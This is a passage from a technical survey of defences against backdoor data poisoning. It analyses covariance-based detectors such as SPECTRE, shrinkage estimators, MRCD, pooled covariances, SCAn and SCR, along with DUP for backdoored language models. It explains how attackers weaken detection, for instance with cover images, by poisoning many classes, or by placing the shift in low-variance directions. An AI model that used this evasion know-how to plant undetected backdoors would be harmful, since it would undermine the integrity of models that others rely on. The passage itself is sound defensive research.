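The proof first shows that the top principal direction after robust whitening is close to the direction of the shift. The squared sine of the angle between them is at most a constant times (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/s⁴, so it shrinks quickly as the separation grows. It then bounds how many poisoned examples fall below the cut along that direction. The proof applies to a score that uses only this direction, while SPECTRE's score also uses the others.

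Wang and colleagues state the theorem for all d dimensions, without a reduction step. They say the reduction mainly saves computation and matters less for the filter's performance. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that no fixed k worked for every attack. A version of the theorem for k dimensions would require the separation to be large enough within the kept subspace, and it is not for case B at k = 100.

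The next table shows how many dimensions each result allows at ε = 5%, ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants.

| Result | Examples required | Largest k, class of 5,000 | Largest k, class of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance theorem for the filter | k²/ε² | 3 | 1 |
| 2022 filtering theorem | k²/ε³ | none | none |
| Newer covariance bound, simplified | ε²k² + k | about 1,200 | 290 |
| Newer covariance bound, for a relative spectral error of 0.1 | 10⁴ε²k² + 100k | 12 | 2 |

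The simplified form of the newer bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues requires only 125 examples at k = 100, and even the running example has that many. But the guarantee applies to the impractical sum-of-squares algorithm, not to SPECTRE's filter. The simplified form also leaves out the extra examples needed for accuracy, which the last row includes, and the full theorem does not cover an ε of 5%.

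Wang and colleagues ran SPECTRE with k = 32 in experiments with 50 clients per round. At ε = 15%, the lowest rate in their main comparison, the theorem would require about 300,000 clients for 32 dimensions. If the estimator subtracts pairs, as SPECTRE's does, 50 clients give only 25 differences, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 32 dimensions.

### Choosing the subspace from the same data

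All of these results also assume that the subspace is independent of the examples, but SPECTRE chooses it from the same poisoned class. When a sample direction has high variance, part of that variance is due to chance. In case B, the variance along the 101st sample direction is 0.092 in the 500 examples, but it would be about 0.029 in new examples from the same mixture. The projected examples therefore do not behave like a fresh Gaussian sample, and the theorems do not apply to them directly.

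One remedy is to split the class in two and project each half onto directions learned from the other half. The clean examples in one half are then independent of the subspace, at least if the attacker did not coordinate the poison with them. However, each subspace is learned from half as many examples. In case B, 250 examples would preserve a separation of about 3.5, compared with 6.3 for 500, and the shift would barely stand out from the noise.

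Another remedy is robust principal component analysis, which looks for the top directions of the clean data. Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020), in *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, gave a filter that finds one such direction:

1. Give every example the same weight and find the top principal direction of the weighted data.
2. Estimate the clean variance along that direction with a robust one-dimensional method.
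3. If it is close to the weighted variance, return the direction.
4. Otherwise, reduce the weights of the examples furthest out along the direction, and repeat.

The clean variance along the returned direction is at least 1 − O(ε log(1/ε)) times the largest clean variance. This guarantee requires about d/(ε log(1/ε))² examples, fewer than estimating the covariance would need, because the algorithm only checks variances along single directions. The data need not be exactly Gaussian. The guarantee also holds when the algorithm reuses the same examples in every round, so this step does not need sample splitting. But with the constant set to 1, it would require about 183,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions at ε = 5%.

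Hayase and colleagues tried both remedies and found that neither improved SPECTRE's performance. There is good reason to expect this of robust principal component analysis, because it removes the variance added by the poison, which is what lifts the direction of the shift into the top k. In case B, the added variance ranks that direction 101st. In the clean covariance, it is one of 1,900 directions with the same variance of 0.01, so nothing favours keeping it. The poison's variance can therefore help the defender choose which directions to keep, even though it distorts the covariance used for whitening.

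### Random projections

A subspace chosen at random is independent of the data by construction. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, used one to test whether two groups have the same mean. They multiply each example by a k × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and apply Hotelling's test to the result. If P is the matrix, the squared separation kept is

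δᵀPᵀ(PΣPᵀ)⁻¹Pδ,

which is never more than the original.

When the clean variance is the same in every direction, the projection from d dimensions to k keeps about k/d of the squared separation on average. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 100 would therefore reduce a separation of 10 to about 1.6. Lopes and colleagues proved a bound for unequal variances and a randomly oriented shift. When k is small compared with d, the squared separation kept is at least about k|δ|²/tr Σ, where |δ| is the length of the shift and tr Σ is the sum of the clean variances.

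The recommended number of dimensions to keep, k, is half the number of examples, n. A larger k keeps more separation but makes the covariance harder to estimate, and these effects balance at k = n/2 if the variances are equal. In simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, k = n/2 was the best of five values when the variances were equal and close to the best when they fell off quickly.

Under a standard approximation, the projection keeps a share λ/(λ + κ) of the squared separation along a direction with clean variance λ, where κ is set so that the shares over all d directions add up to k. The table applies this to the running example and compares the result with that for the top sample directions, measuring every separation with the exact clean covariance.

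| Dimensions kept | Separation, case A | Separation, case B |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Top 100 | about 4 | almost 0 |
| Top 101 | about 4 | 6.3 |
| Random 100 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Random 250 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Random projection to k = 100 retains some of the signal in case B, and it does not depend on one critical direction. With k = 250, the poison in case B would raise Hotelling's statistic by about six standard deviations if the defender already knew which 25 examples to compare with the rest, compared with only 0.05 for the test without whitening described in the previous section. But a defender does not know which examples to compare, and separations of 1.3 or 2.9 are too small to sort individual examples reliably.

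A random projection is chosen independently of the data, so the covariance theorem applies to the projected data, which are often closer to Gaussian than the originals. But for 500 examples at ε = 5%, the theorem holds only in one dimension. Projecting onto a single random direction would keep a separation of about 0.12 in case A and 0.03 in case B, so the guarantee would hold but the poison would be undetectable.

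Results also vary from one random matrix to the next. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (Ouyang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the squared separation kept is of order k/d for any fixed shift when the clean variances lie between fixed bounds. It also showed that a weak shift can become undetectable after projection. To depend less on a single draw, the paper runs Hotelling's test on many projections, converts each p-value p to tan(π(0.5 − p)) and averages the results. Very small p-values become large numbers that dominate the average. For Gaussian data, the upper tail of this average follows a known distribution, so the threshold can be set without simulations.

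A defender could similarly average each example's squared Mahalanobis distance over many random projections. On average, the matrix Pᵀ(PΣPᵀ)⁻¹P is close to (Σ + κI)⁻¹, with the same κ as above. Averaging therefore has nearly the same effect as keeping all dimensions and adding κ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, which is a form of shrinkage.

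## Shrinking the covariance estimate

Shrinkage keeps every dimension and pulls the estimated variances towards their average, so a defender can whiten a class that has fewer examples than dimensions. However, this raises the estimated variance in low-variance directions, which makes poison there harder to detect, and the usual rule for choosing the amount of shrinkage doesn't account for this. Poisoned examples also still influence the estimate. Some estimators combine shrinkage with protection against outliers, but their guarantees are too weak to help much with a small class.

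### How linear shrinkage works

Let S be the ordinary covariance of the class and m = tr S/d its average variance. Linear shrinkage replaces S with

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, and a variance of λ becomes (1 − ρ)λ + ρm. Directions in which the sample has no variance at all get ρm, so the matrix has an inverse for any ρ above 0.

Shrinkage also lets examples differ in their distance from the mean. In the running example, whitening with the class's own unshrunk covariance puts all 500 examples at the same distance. If an example's squared distance is ten times the typical value when measured with the shrunk covariance of the other examples, including it in the estimate reduces that to 1.3 times at ρ = 0.026 and 3.8 times at ρ = 0.5.

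The statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed the standard way to choose ρ. They minimise the expected squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the shrunk estimate and the true covariance Σ. If a² is the squared Frobenius distance from Σ to mI, and b² is the expected squared distance from S to Σ, the expected loss is approximately

(1 − ρ)²b² + ρ²a²,

which is smallest at ρ = b²/(a² + b²). The defender can estimate both parts from the data. The squared distance from S to mI estimates a² + b², and the scatter of the individual matrices xxᵀ around their average gives b². Chen, Wiesel and Hero (2010), in *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices*, note that this choice is asymptotically optimal for any distribution.

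For clean data from the running example, a² is about 99,500 and b² about 2,660, so ρ is 0.026. Since m is 0.55, even this small ρ adds 0.014 to each variance, which is more than the true variance of 0.01 in each of the 1,900 weakest directions.

### From Mahalanobis distance to ordinary distance

At ρ = 0 the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and at ρ = 1 it is the squared ordinary distance divided by m. Suppose the defender knows the exact clean covariance and shrinks it with ρ = 0.5. The variance along the shift in case B rises from 0.01 to 0.28, so the poison adds 1/0.28, or about 3.5, to an example's squared distance, compared with 100 under exact whitening. The standard deviation of the clean scores also falls, from 63 to 19.5, but the poison's contribution still drops from about 1.6 standard deviations to 0.2.

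The table gives this figure for both cases. The last two columns replace the exact covariance with one estimated from a separate clean set of 500 examples, using a standard approximation from random matrix theory. At ρ = 0, they show the limit as ρ approaches 0.

| ρ | Case A, exact covariance | Case B, exact covariance | Case A, estimated | Case B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
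| 0.026 (Ledoit–Wolf) | 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Shrinkage helps in case A, even when the covariance is exact. Exact whitening gives the 1,900 weakest directions the same weight as the others, and in case A they contribute only noise to the total. Shrinkage reduces their weight, but this also weakens the signal in case B, where the shift lies along one of them.

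Estimating the covariance from 500 examples itself acts like shrinkage. Even as ρ approaches 0, the estimate behaves on average as if every true variance were 0.037 larger, so the estimated columns start higher in case A and lower in case B.

None of these scores reliably separates individual poisoned examples from clean ones. If the two groups' mean scores are one standard deviation apart, a threshold that 5% of clean examples exceed would catch only about a quarter of the poisoned ones.

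Shrinkage loses signal gradually, so a defender who picks a slightly wrong ρ loses only a little, whereas one who drops dimensions can lose almost all the separation in case B by keeping one direction too few. But a method that looks only for the direction of greatest variance still has a sharp limit on ρ. With the exact clean covariance, the shift in case B stops being the top direction once ρ exceeds about 0.08, because the ten strongest directions overtake it. In case A this happens at about 0.58.

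### Why the best estimate is not the best detector

Ledoit and Wolf's loss measures absolute errors, so the directions with the most variance dominate it, whereas whitening depends on relative errors.

Suppose the ten strongest directions in the running example had a variance of 1,000 instead of 100. Exact whitening would cancel the change and leave the poison as visible as before. The Ledoit–Wolf ρ would barely move, from 0.026 to 0.022, but the average variance m would rise from 0.55 to 5.05, so shrinkage would add 0.11 to every variance instead of 0.014. With an estimated covariance, noise in directions unrelated to the trigger would reduce the poison's contribution in case B from 0.78 to 0.38 standard deviations.

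The rule also doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. With an estimated covariance, the best ρ is around 0.3 or 0.4 for case A and as close to 0 as possible for case B, but Ledoit–Wolf gives 0.026 for both. To tune ρ for detection, a defender would have to assume something about the direction of the shift.

Balachandran (2026) measured the difference on real networks in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. The detector flags unfamiliar inputs rather than poison, but it uses the same score. It switches off random sets of attention heads in a transformer, summarises the network's responses in 77 numbers, and computes a Mahalanobis distance with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance fitted to familiar data. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one.

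| Familiar data → unfamiliar data | Ledoit–Wolf | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → newsgroup posts | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.908 |
| The same, with random noise instead of switched-off heads | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 → photographs of house numbers | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Scanned documents → advertisements | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
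| Scanned documents → forms | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Film reviews → sentence pairs from MNLI | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.808 |

In four of the six settings, full shrinkage gives the best detection, and Ledoit–Wolf does about as well as no shrinkage. Ledoit–Wolf chooses the amount of shrinkage based only on estimation error, and a covariance in 77 dimensions is easy to estimate, so it presumably shrinks little.

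Balachandran attributes the gain from shrinkage to the signal lying mostly in high-variance directions. In the four settings, the tenth of directions with the most variance held 86% to 94% of the squared shift between familiar and unfamiliar data. The tenth with the least variance held at most 0.5%, yet it accounted for 9% to 27% of the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. Errors in the smallest estimated variances therefore add noise in directions that carry almost no signal. Case A shows that part of the gain would remain even without these errors.

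Shrinkage recovers only some of the available signal. On film reviews and newsgroup posts, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both reached 0.994, while shrinkage with the best ρ reached 0.908. The distance scores lower because it adds up the noise from all 77 directions, while the classifier learns which direction matters.

These results are of limited help to defenders because backdoor poison often lies outside the high-variance directions. SPECTRE needed whitening to find any of the poison in the 125-image pixel and wave attacks, and shrinkage would undo part of that whitening.

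### Shrinkage leaves the poison in the estimate

Shrinkage corrects errors that come from having too few examples, but it doesn't correct contamination, because S still includes the poisoned examples. With unlimited data and ρ = 0, the resulting masking cuts the poison's contribution to the squared distance in case B from 100 to 17. At ρ = 0.5, shrinkage alone cuts the contribution from 100 to 3.5, and masking lowers it only slightly further, to 3.3.

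Distant outliers do more damage because they also inflate m, which increases the amount that shrinkage adds. In *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017) tested the Ledoit–Wolf estimator on simulated Gaussian data in which they replaced 20% of the examples with outliers. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an exact estimate. With 800 examples in 100 dimensions, the outliers raised the divergence from 29 to 908.

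### The minimum regularised covariance determinant

Boudt and colleagues' own estimator, the MRCD, combines shrinkage with trimming. It looks for the h examples whose shrunk covariance has the smallest determinant, meaning the smallest product of variances along the principal directions. By default h is 75% of the class. The older version without shrinkage needs h to be larger than the dimension, since otherwise every subset has a determinant of zero. The algorithm works as follows:

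1. Centre each coordinate on its median and divide it by a robust measure of its spread.
2. Compute six different robust starting estimates, and for each take the h examples closest to the centre.
3. For each subset, find the smallest ρ that keeps the condition number below a limit, for which the paper recommends 50. Settle on one ρ for all subsets, usually the largest of the six, or the median if the values are high.
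4. Compute the mean and shrunk covariance of a subset, replace the subset with the h examples closest under that covariance, and repeat until it stops changing.
5. Keep the subset with the smallest determinant and undo the scaling from step 1.

Boudt and colleagues proved that step 4 never increases the determinant. The algorithm can still stop at a subset that doesn't have the lowest determinant overall, so it uses several starting points. When d is larger than h, it only has to invert an h × h matrix, so high dimension isn't a computational obstacle.

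MRCD can work with fewer examples than dimensions. In a dataset of 39 gasoline samples measured at 226 wavelengths, MRCD distances flagged all six samples that contained added ethanol. The researchers had set h to 33 after seeing the estimate change abruptly at 34.

Under its breakdown guarantee, outliers cannot push an estimated variance to zero as long as ρ is above 0. They also cannot inflate the estimate without limit as long as at least h of the examples are clean, so the default h tolerates up to 25% outliers.

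The next table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence in simulations with h set to 75% and the identity matrix as the target. These simulations show what this guarantee does not cover.

| Examples | Dimensions | Ledoit–Wolf, clean | Ledoit–Wolf, 20% outliers | MRCD, clean | MRCD, 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 29 | 908 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 58 | 638 | 43 | 42 |
| 200 | 200 | 117 | 669 | 172 | 175 |
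| 200 | 400 | 301 | 946 | 598 | 586 |

The outliers barely affect the MRCD, but its error grows about 60-fold from the first row to the last, even on clean data. With 200 clean examples in 400 dimensions, its error is twice that of Ledoit–Wolf, partly because the MRCD discards a quarter of the examples.

The researchers also placed the outliers in these tests very far away, at a distance of 50 along the direction of least variance. The standard deviation in that direction is at most 1, so the separation was at least 50. Trimming by distance is much less effective against the poison in the running example. Unless the coordinates line up with the principal directions, a condition number of 50 requires a ρ of about 0.8. With the exact covariance and that ρ, the quarter of the class with the largest distances would contain roughly 14 of the 25 poisoned examples in case A and seven in case B,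 compared with six in a random quarter.

### Regularised Tyler estimators

Another family of estimators reduces the weight of distant examples instead of removing them. The statistician David Tyler's estimator is the solution of

Σ̂ = (d/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ / (xᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the centred examples. Each example enters divided by its own squared Mahalanobis distance, so only its direction matters, and moving it further out along the same line changes nothing. The equation has no solution when n is less than d, because the right-hand side then has no inverse.

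Chen and colleagues added shrinkage. Starting from any invertible matrix, their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Compute the right-hand side of Tyler's equation with the current estimate, multiply it by 1 − ρ and add ρI.
2. Rescale the result so that its diagonal entries sum to d.

They proved that this converges to a unique solution for any n and d, as long as ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. In *Regularized Tyler's Scatter Estimator*, Sun, Babu and Palomar (2014) studied a version that omits the rescaling and minimises an explicit penalised likelihood. For continuous data, this version has a solution only if n > (1 − ρ)d, so ρ must be above 0.75 in the running example.

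To choose ρ, Chen and colleagues follow Ledoit and Wolf and minimise the expected squared Frobenius error. If the true covariance has trace d, the best value for their estimator is

ρ = [d² + (1 − 2/d) tr Σ²] / [d² − nd − 2n + (n + 1 + 2(n − 1)/d) tr Σ²],

with an estimate in place of the unknown tr Σ². For the running example this gives 0.026, the same as Ledoit–Wolf. *Regularized M-estimators of scatter matrix* (2014) also derives ρ from a mean squared error, in that case for the shape of the matrix. Neither rule considers detection.

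In simulations with 5 to 225 examples in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues' estimator was considerably more accurate than Ledoit–Wolf on heavy-tailed data and about as accurate on Gaussian data. Heavy-tailed examples vary widely in length, and dividing by the squared distance corrects for that. It does much less against the cluster of poison in case B, where the poisoned examples are barely further from the mean than the clean ones, even under the exact covariance. Tyler's weights would be only about 5% lower for the poisoned examples, so nearly all the poison would stay in the estimate.

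### Why not breaking down is a weak guarantee

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad examples that can make an estimated variance arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero. For Tyler-type estimators without shrinkage, *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) reports an upper bound of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 2,000 dimensions, this is less than one example in a class of 500. The outliers that cause breakdown lie together in a low-dimensional subspace.

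Shrinkage can raise the breakdown point all the way to 100%. Tyler and Yi (2020), in *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance*, gave a short proof for estimators of the form

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)(1/n) Σᵢ u(sᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + ρI, with sᵢ = xᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ xᵢ,

where u is a weight function such that s·u(s) never exceeds a constant c. Every variance of Σ̂ is at least ρ, because of the last term. Let λ be the largest variance. An example adds at most cλ to the average, and only along its own direction, so λ ≤ (1 − ρ)cλ + ρ. If (1 − ρ)c is less than 1, it follows that

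λ ≤ ρ / (1 − (1 − ρ)c).

Both bounds hold for any data, even if every example is poisoned, so they do not limit how far the estimate can be from the clean covariance. For example, when ρ = 1, the estimate is always the identity matrix, which never breaks down but contains no information about the class. The theorem for the covariance filter does limit the error, by an amount that does not grow with the dimension d, but it needs about d² examples.

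For Tyler's own weights, c equals d, so in the running example the bounds apply only if ρ is above 0.9995. Tyler, Yi and Nordhausen (2023) proved a more flexible bound in *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices*. If b = (1 − ρ)d is at least 1 and n is the number of clean examples, the breakdown point is at least (n − b)/((n − 1)b). To guarantee resistance to 5% poison in the running example, b must be at most about 19, so ρ must be at least 0.99. For Gaussian data, shrinking this much has roughly the same effect as adding 10 to every variance, which is a thousand times the clean variance along the shift in case B. The poison would then add only about 0.02 standard deviations to the score.

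Tyler and colleagues describe the same conflict as one between breakdown and bias. In one example, a 50-dimensional Gaussian has ten times as much variance in one direction as in each of the others. With a weight function and ρ for which breakdown is impossible, the estimated ratio is 1.05 instead of 10, and more data would not correct it. Subtracting the ρI term afterwards brings the ratio back to about 8 and keeps the high breakdown point. But the subtraction requires examples that span all the dimensions, so it can't be used for a class with fewer examples than dimensions.

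### Shrinkage with clean calibration data

A defender who has some clean data can fit the shrunk covariance to it, so that no poison enters the estimate. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, did this for language models. Their method screens the inputs to a model that may already contain a backdoor, using a small set of clean texts:

1. Split the clean texts in half. On one half, find the three layers in which the classes are most clearly separated.
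2. In each of these layers, compute the mean of all the texts and a shrunk covariance shared by all classes.
3. Score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, combined over the three layers.
4. Add a second score, with a weight of 10%, that measures how far a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer.
5. Flag inputs above a threshold that 5% of the other half of the clean texts exceed.

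The tests covered four attacks. One inserts a rare word, one inserts a fixed sentence, one rewrites the text in a biblical style, and one rewrites it with a particular sentence structure. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the distance alone on film reviews.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.9 | 85.7 | 95.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| Biblical style | 88.1 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
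| Sentence structure | 89.3 | 97.3 | 91.8 |

The second score made a large difference in only one of these settings, raising the result for BART and the rare word to 99.3%. Averaged over four models, three datasets and all four attacks, the full method reached 98.1%. It missed 6.3% of the poisoned inputs and flagged 5.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a class of 475 clean and 25 poisoned examples would remove about 23 of the poisoned examples and 28 of the clean ones. Some individual results were weaker than the average, such as 44% of the poison missed on BERT with the sentence-structure trigger.

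Hu and colleagues report that detection remained competitive with only 200 clean texts, which leaves 100 for the covariance. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so the ordinary covariance of those 100 texts would have no inverse. Shrinkage makes the distance computable in this case, but the experiments do not show how much it contributes to detection, because they varied the layers, the weight of the second score and the number of clean texts, but not the type of covariance estimate. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement over an earlier distance-based detector, which averaged 84.1%, mainly to the choice of layers.

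## Using examples from other classes or a clean reference set

A defender can also keep every dimension and take the missing examples from other classes or from a set known to be clean. In the running example, pooling 200 classes removes most of the sampling error and nearly all of the masking, provided the classes vary in the same way.

### Pooling the classes

The pooled covariance centres each class on its own mean and averages over all the examples:

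Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_(i in class c) (x_i − μ̂_c)(x_i − μ̂_c)ᵀ,

where μ̂_c is the mean of class c and N is the total number of examples. Outlier detectors based on Mahalanobis distance commonly use this estimate, including *MahaVar*. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write it as an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size.

Suppose the class in the running example is one of 200 classes that all have the same size and clean covariance, and the other 199 contain no poison.

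| | Target class alone | 200 classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 500 | 100,000 |
| Examples per dimension | 0.25 | 50 |
| Poison fraction | 5% | 0.025% |
| Relative spectral error from sampling | no inverse | about 0.3 |
| Case A: separation of 4 after masking | 3.0 | 3.99 |
| Case B: separation of 10 after masking | 4.2 | 9.9 |

The poison adds only 1/200 as much variance to the pool as to its own class, so the masking nearly disappears. After whitening, a true separation of s becomes s / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)s²/200), where ε is still the poisoned fraction of the class, 5%. The upper limit on the whitened separation rises from 4.6 to 65, so even an ordinary covariance estimate from the pool is nearly good enough.

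The pool also meets the newer sample bounds if constants and logarithms are ignored. Its poison fraction is far below 1/√d (2.2% in 2,000 dimensions), so about d examples should be enough. But these factors matter. The logarithmic factor raises the error bound of Duchi and colleagues for this pool from 0.15 to about 1.7, which is too large to be useful. The fuller bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires at least d/α² examples, or 200,000 at an error of α = 0.1.

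Even with pooling, the defender still has to find the poison among the target class's 500 examples. By the Wang and Yao threshold, the poison must raise the whitened variance in some direction above 3.05 to be visible, compared with 3 if the covariance were known exactly. Case B reaches about 5.6 and is visible, but case A reaches only 1.76. Keeping only the top 100 directions of the pool lowers the threshold to 1.45, which makes case A visible but hides case B, so a defender would have to search both with all directions and with only the top 100.

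### When the target class varies differently

Pooling assumes that the target class has the same covariance as the average class. To see what happens otherwise, take two directions in which the pool has variance 1. The trigger shifts the poison along the second direction and has no effect on the first. If the target class's clean variances are r₁ and r₂, its variances after whitening with the pool are

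r₁ along the first direction and r₂(1 + ε(1 − ε)s²) along the second.

The variance is larger along the shift than in the other direction only if r₁/r₂ is below 1 + ε(1 − ε)s², which is 1.76 in case A and 5.75 in case B. For example, the target class might have clean variances of r₁ = 1.5 and r₂ = 0.8 because its photographs have unusually varied backgrounds. In case A, the variance along the shift would be 0.8 × 1.76 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 in the other direction, so a filter that uses the direction of largest variance would remove clean images with unusual backgrounds. In case B, the variance along the shift would be 4.6, and the filter would still find the poison.

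Small rotations do more damage when the variances are very unequal. Suppose the pool has variances of 100 and 0.01 in two directions, and the target class has the same variances but its axes are tilted by one degree. Its variance along the pool's weak direction is then 100 sin²(1°) + 0.01 cos²(1°), or about 0.04, four times the pool's. After whitening, the clean examples have a variance of 4.8 in one direction. A tilt of 1.14 degrees raises this to 5.75, as much as the poison produces in case B.

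### Do class covariances agree?

Researchers often pool data across classes for practical reasons, without evidence that the classes have similar covariances. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses one covariance for all classes because each has too few examples to estimate its own. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) pools language-model representations and applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because separate estimates break down with two examples per class.

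Müller and Hein measured the agreement directly, on networks trained to classify ImageNet. For each class they took the difference between its covariance and the pooled one, whitened it with the pooled covariance to get a matrix A, and averaged the squared relative error in variance over all directions u:

E[(uᵀAu)²] = (2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2)).

The average over classes ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across networks, equivalent to a typical difference of 22% to 51% in variance. With about 1,300 images per class, sampling error would account for only about 0.002 if the data were Gaussian, so most of the difference is real.

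These figures are a poor measure of the mismatches that matter most for finding poison. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions mixes nearly all of the principal directions, so the measure mainly picks up differences in a class's overall spread, which a defender could correct with one scale factor per class. The one-degree tilt above would add less than 0.0001 to the measure in 1,000 dimensions, yet it almost hides the poison in case B.

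Scaling every representation to length 1 improved the agreement for all but one of the networks, and the highest value fell to 0.18. Müller and Hein also found that the class variances moved closer to the pooled variance in individual directions, including one with high variance and one with low variance. Across 44 networks, this scaling reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed from 42.5% to 34.9%.

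How a pooled covariance compares with separate class covariances depends on how many examples each class has. In *DEFTS* (2026), which classifies images from a handful of labelled examples, the pooled covariance did better with two or four examples per class, but the gap nearly closed at eight and 16. *Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites several works in which class-specific covariances helped outlier detection. *FeCAM* (2023) found that classes have different distributions when the network was not trained on them. This is a concern for a defender who uses a network trained elsewhere so that the poison does not influence the representations.

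Before pooling covariances across classes, a defender could test whether they agree. *BayesTTA* (2025) uses Box's M test, which compares the determinants of the class covariances. The test requires invertible covariances, so *BayesTTA* transforms them first. If a class has fewer examples than dimensions, the defender would also have to shrink the covariance or reduce the dimension, and either step could hide a mismatch in the low-variance directions.

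### Poison in many classes and in the class mean

An attacker can undo the gain by poisoning many classes. If a fraction q of the classes each contain 5% poison with the same shift, the measured separation is s / √(1 + 0.0475qs²). In case B, the separation is 8.2 when a tenth of the classes are poisoned and 4.2 when all of them are, which is as low as without pooling. The pool's poison fraction passes 1/√d once 90 of the 200 classes are poisoned. Shifts that differ between classes cause much less masking, because each one affects only a small part of the pool.

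The class mean is a separate problem because each class has to estimate its own. In case B, 5% poison moves the mean by only half a standard deviation. But if half the class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, five standard deviations from each. The covariance may still reveal two groups, but we cannot tell from the distances which one is clean.

### SCAn

A backdoor defence called SCAn, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, combines a shared covariance with a test for two groups. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, which has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. The method has five steps:

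1. On a set of clean images, estimate the covariance B of the identities and the covariance W of the variations with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. This alternates between estimating the two parts of each representation and updating the covariances.
2. Estimate the identity of each class in the training data. For a class of m images with average x̄, measured from the overall mean, the formula simplifies to B(B + W/m)⁻¹x̄, which is the class mean pulled slightly towards the overall mean.
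3. Split each class into two groups at random and estimate an identity for each, μ₁ and μ₂. Reassign the images with a cut along W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Compute J, the amount by which the sum of squared Mahalanobis distances falls when two identities replace one.
5. Flag a class if its J is more than about 7.4 times the usual deviation from the median over all classes.

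The comparison in step 5 matters because the algorithm searches for the best split, and even a clean class always has some split that scores well. In the running example with the exact covariance, a split chosen in advance would give a clean class a J of about 2,000, but the best split could reach about 3,900. The correct split gives about 4,400 in case B and 2,400 in case A. SCAn could therefore detect case B if it found the correct split, but case A would look like a clean class.

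Tang and colleagues also designed an attack, TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The table gives the share of clean classes that each defence flagged when it caught 95% of the target classes. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes every image's label. Activation Clustering uses independent component analysis to reduce each class to ten dimensions, then splits it into two clusters.

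| Defence | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

The poison fractions in these tests were far higher than 5%. GTSRB classes average 912 images, and TaCT added 800 to the target class, so nearly half of a typical target class was poisoned. For the same separation, the signal in J, nε(1 − ε)s², is then about 18 times as large as in the running example. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 attack images made up a sixth of the class.

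SCAn used 1,000 clean images in the comparison. Tang and colleagues report that it also worked when clean data made up only 0.3% of the dataset, or when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. For GTSRB, 0.3% is about 118 images, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 512 dimensions.

Poisoning several classes weakens the comparison with the median. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight triggers, each for a different class. On GTSRB, raising the clean data to 18% let SCAn handle 21 target classes out of 43. If more than half of the classes are poisoned, the median comes from poisoned classes. But such an attack is easier to notice, since on ImageNet it lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%.

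### SCR: clean references without a covariance

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, avoid estimating a covariance. They use 30 clean images per class to explain as much of each representation as possible, then look for a shift that many of the remainders share:

1. Approximate each representation by a weighted average of the clean representations from its class. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise the squared distance, with a small penalty for uneven weights.
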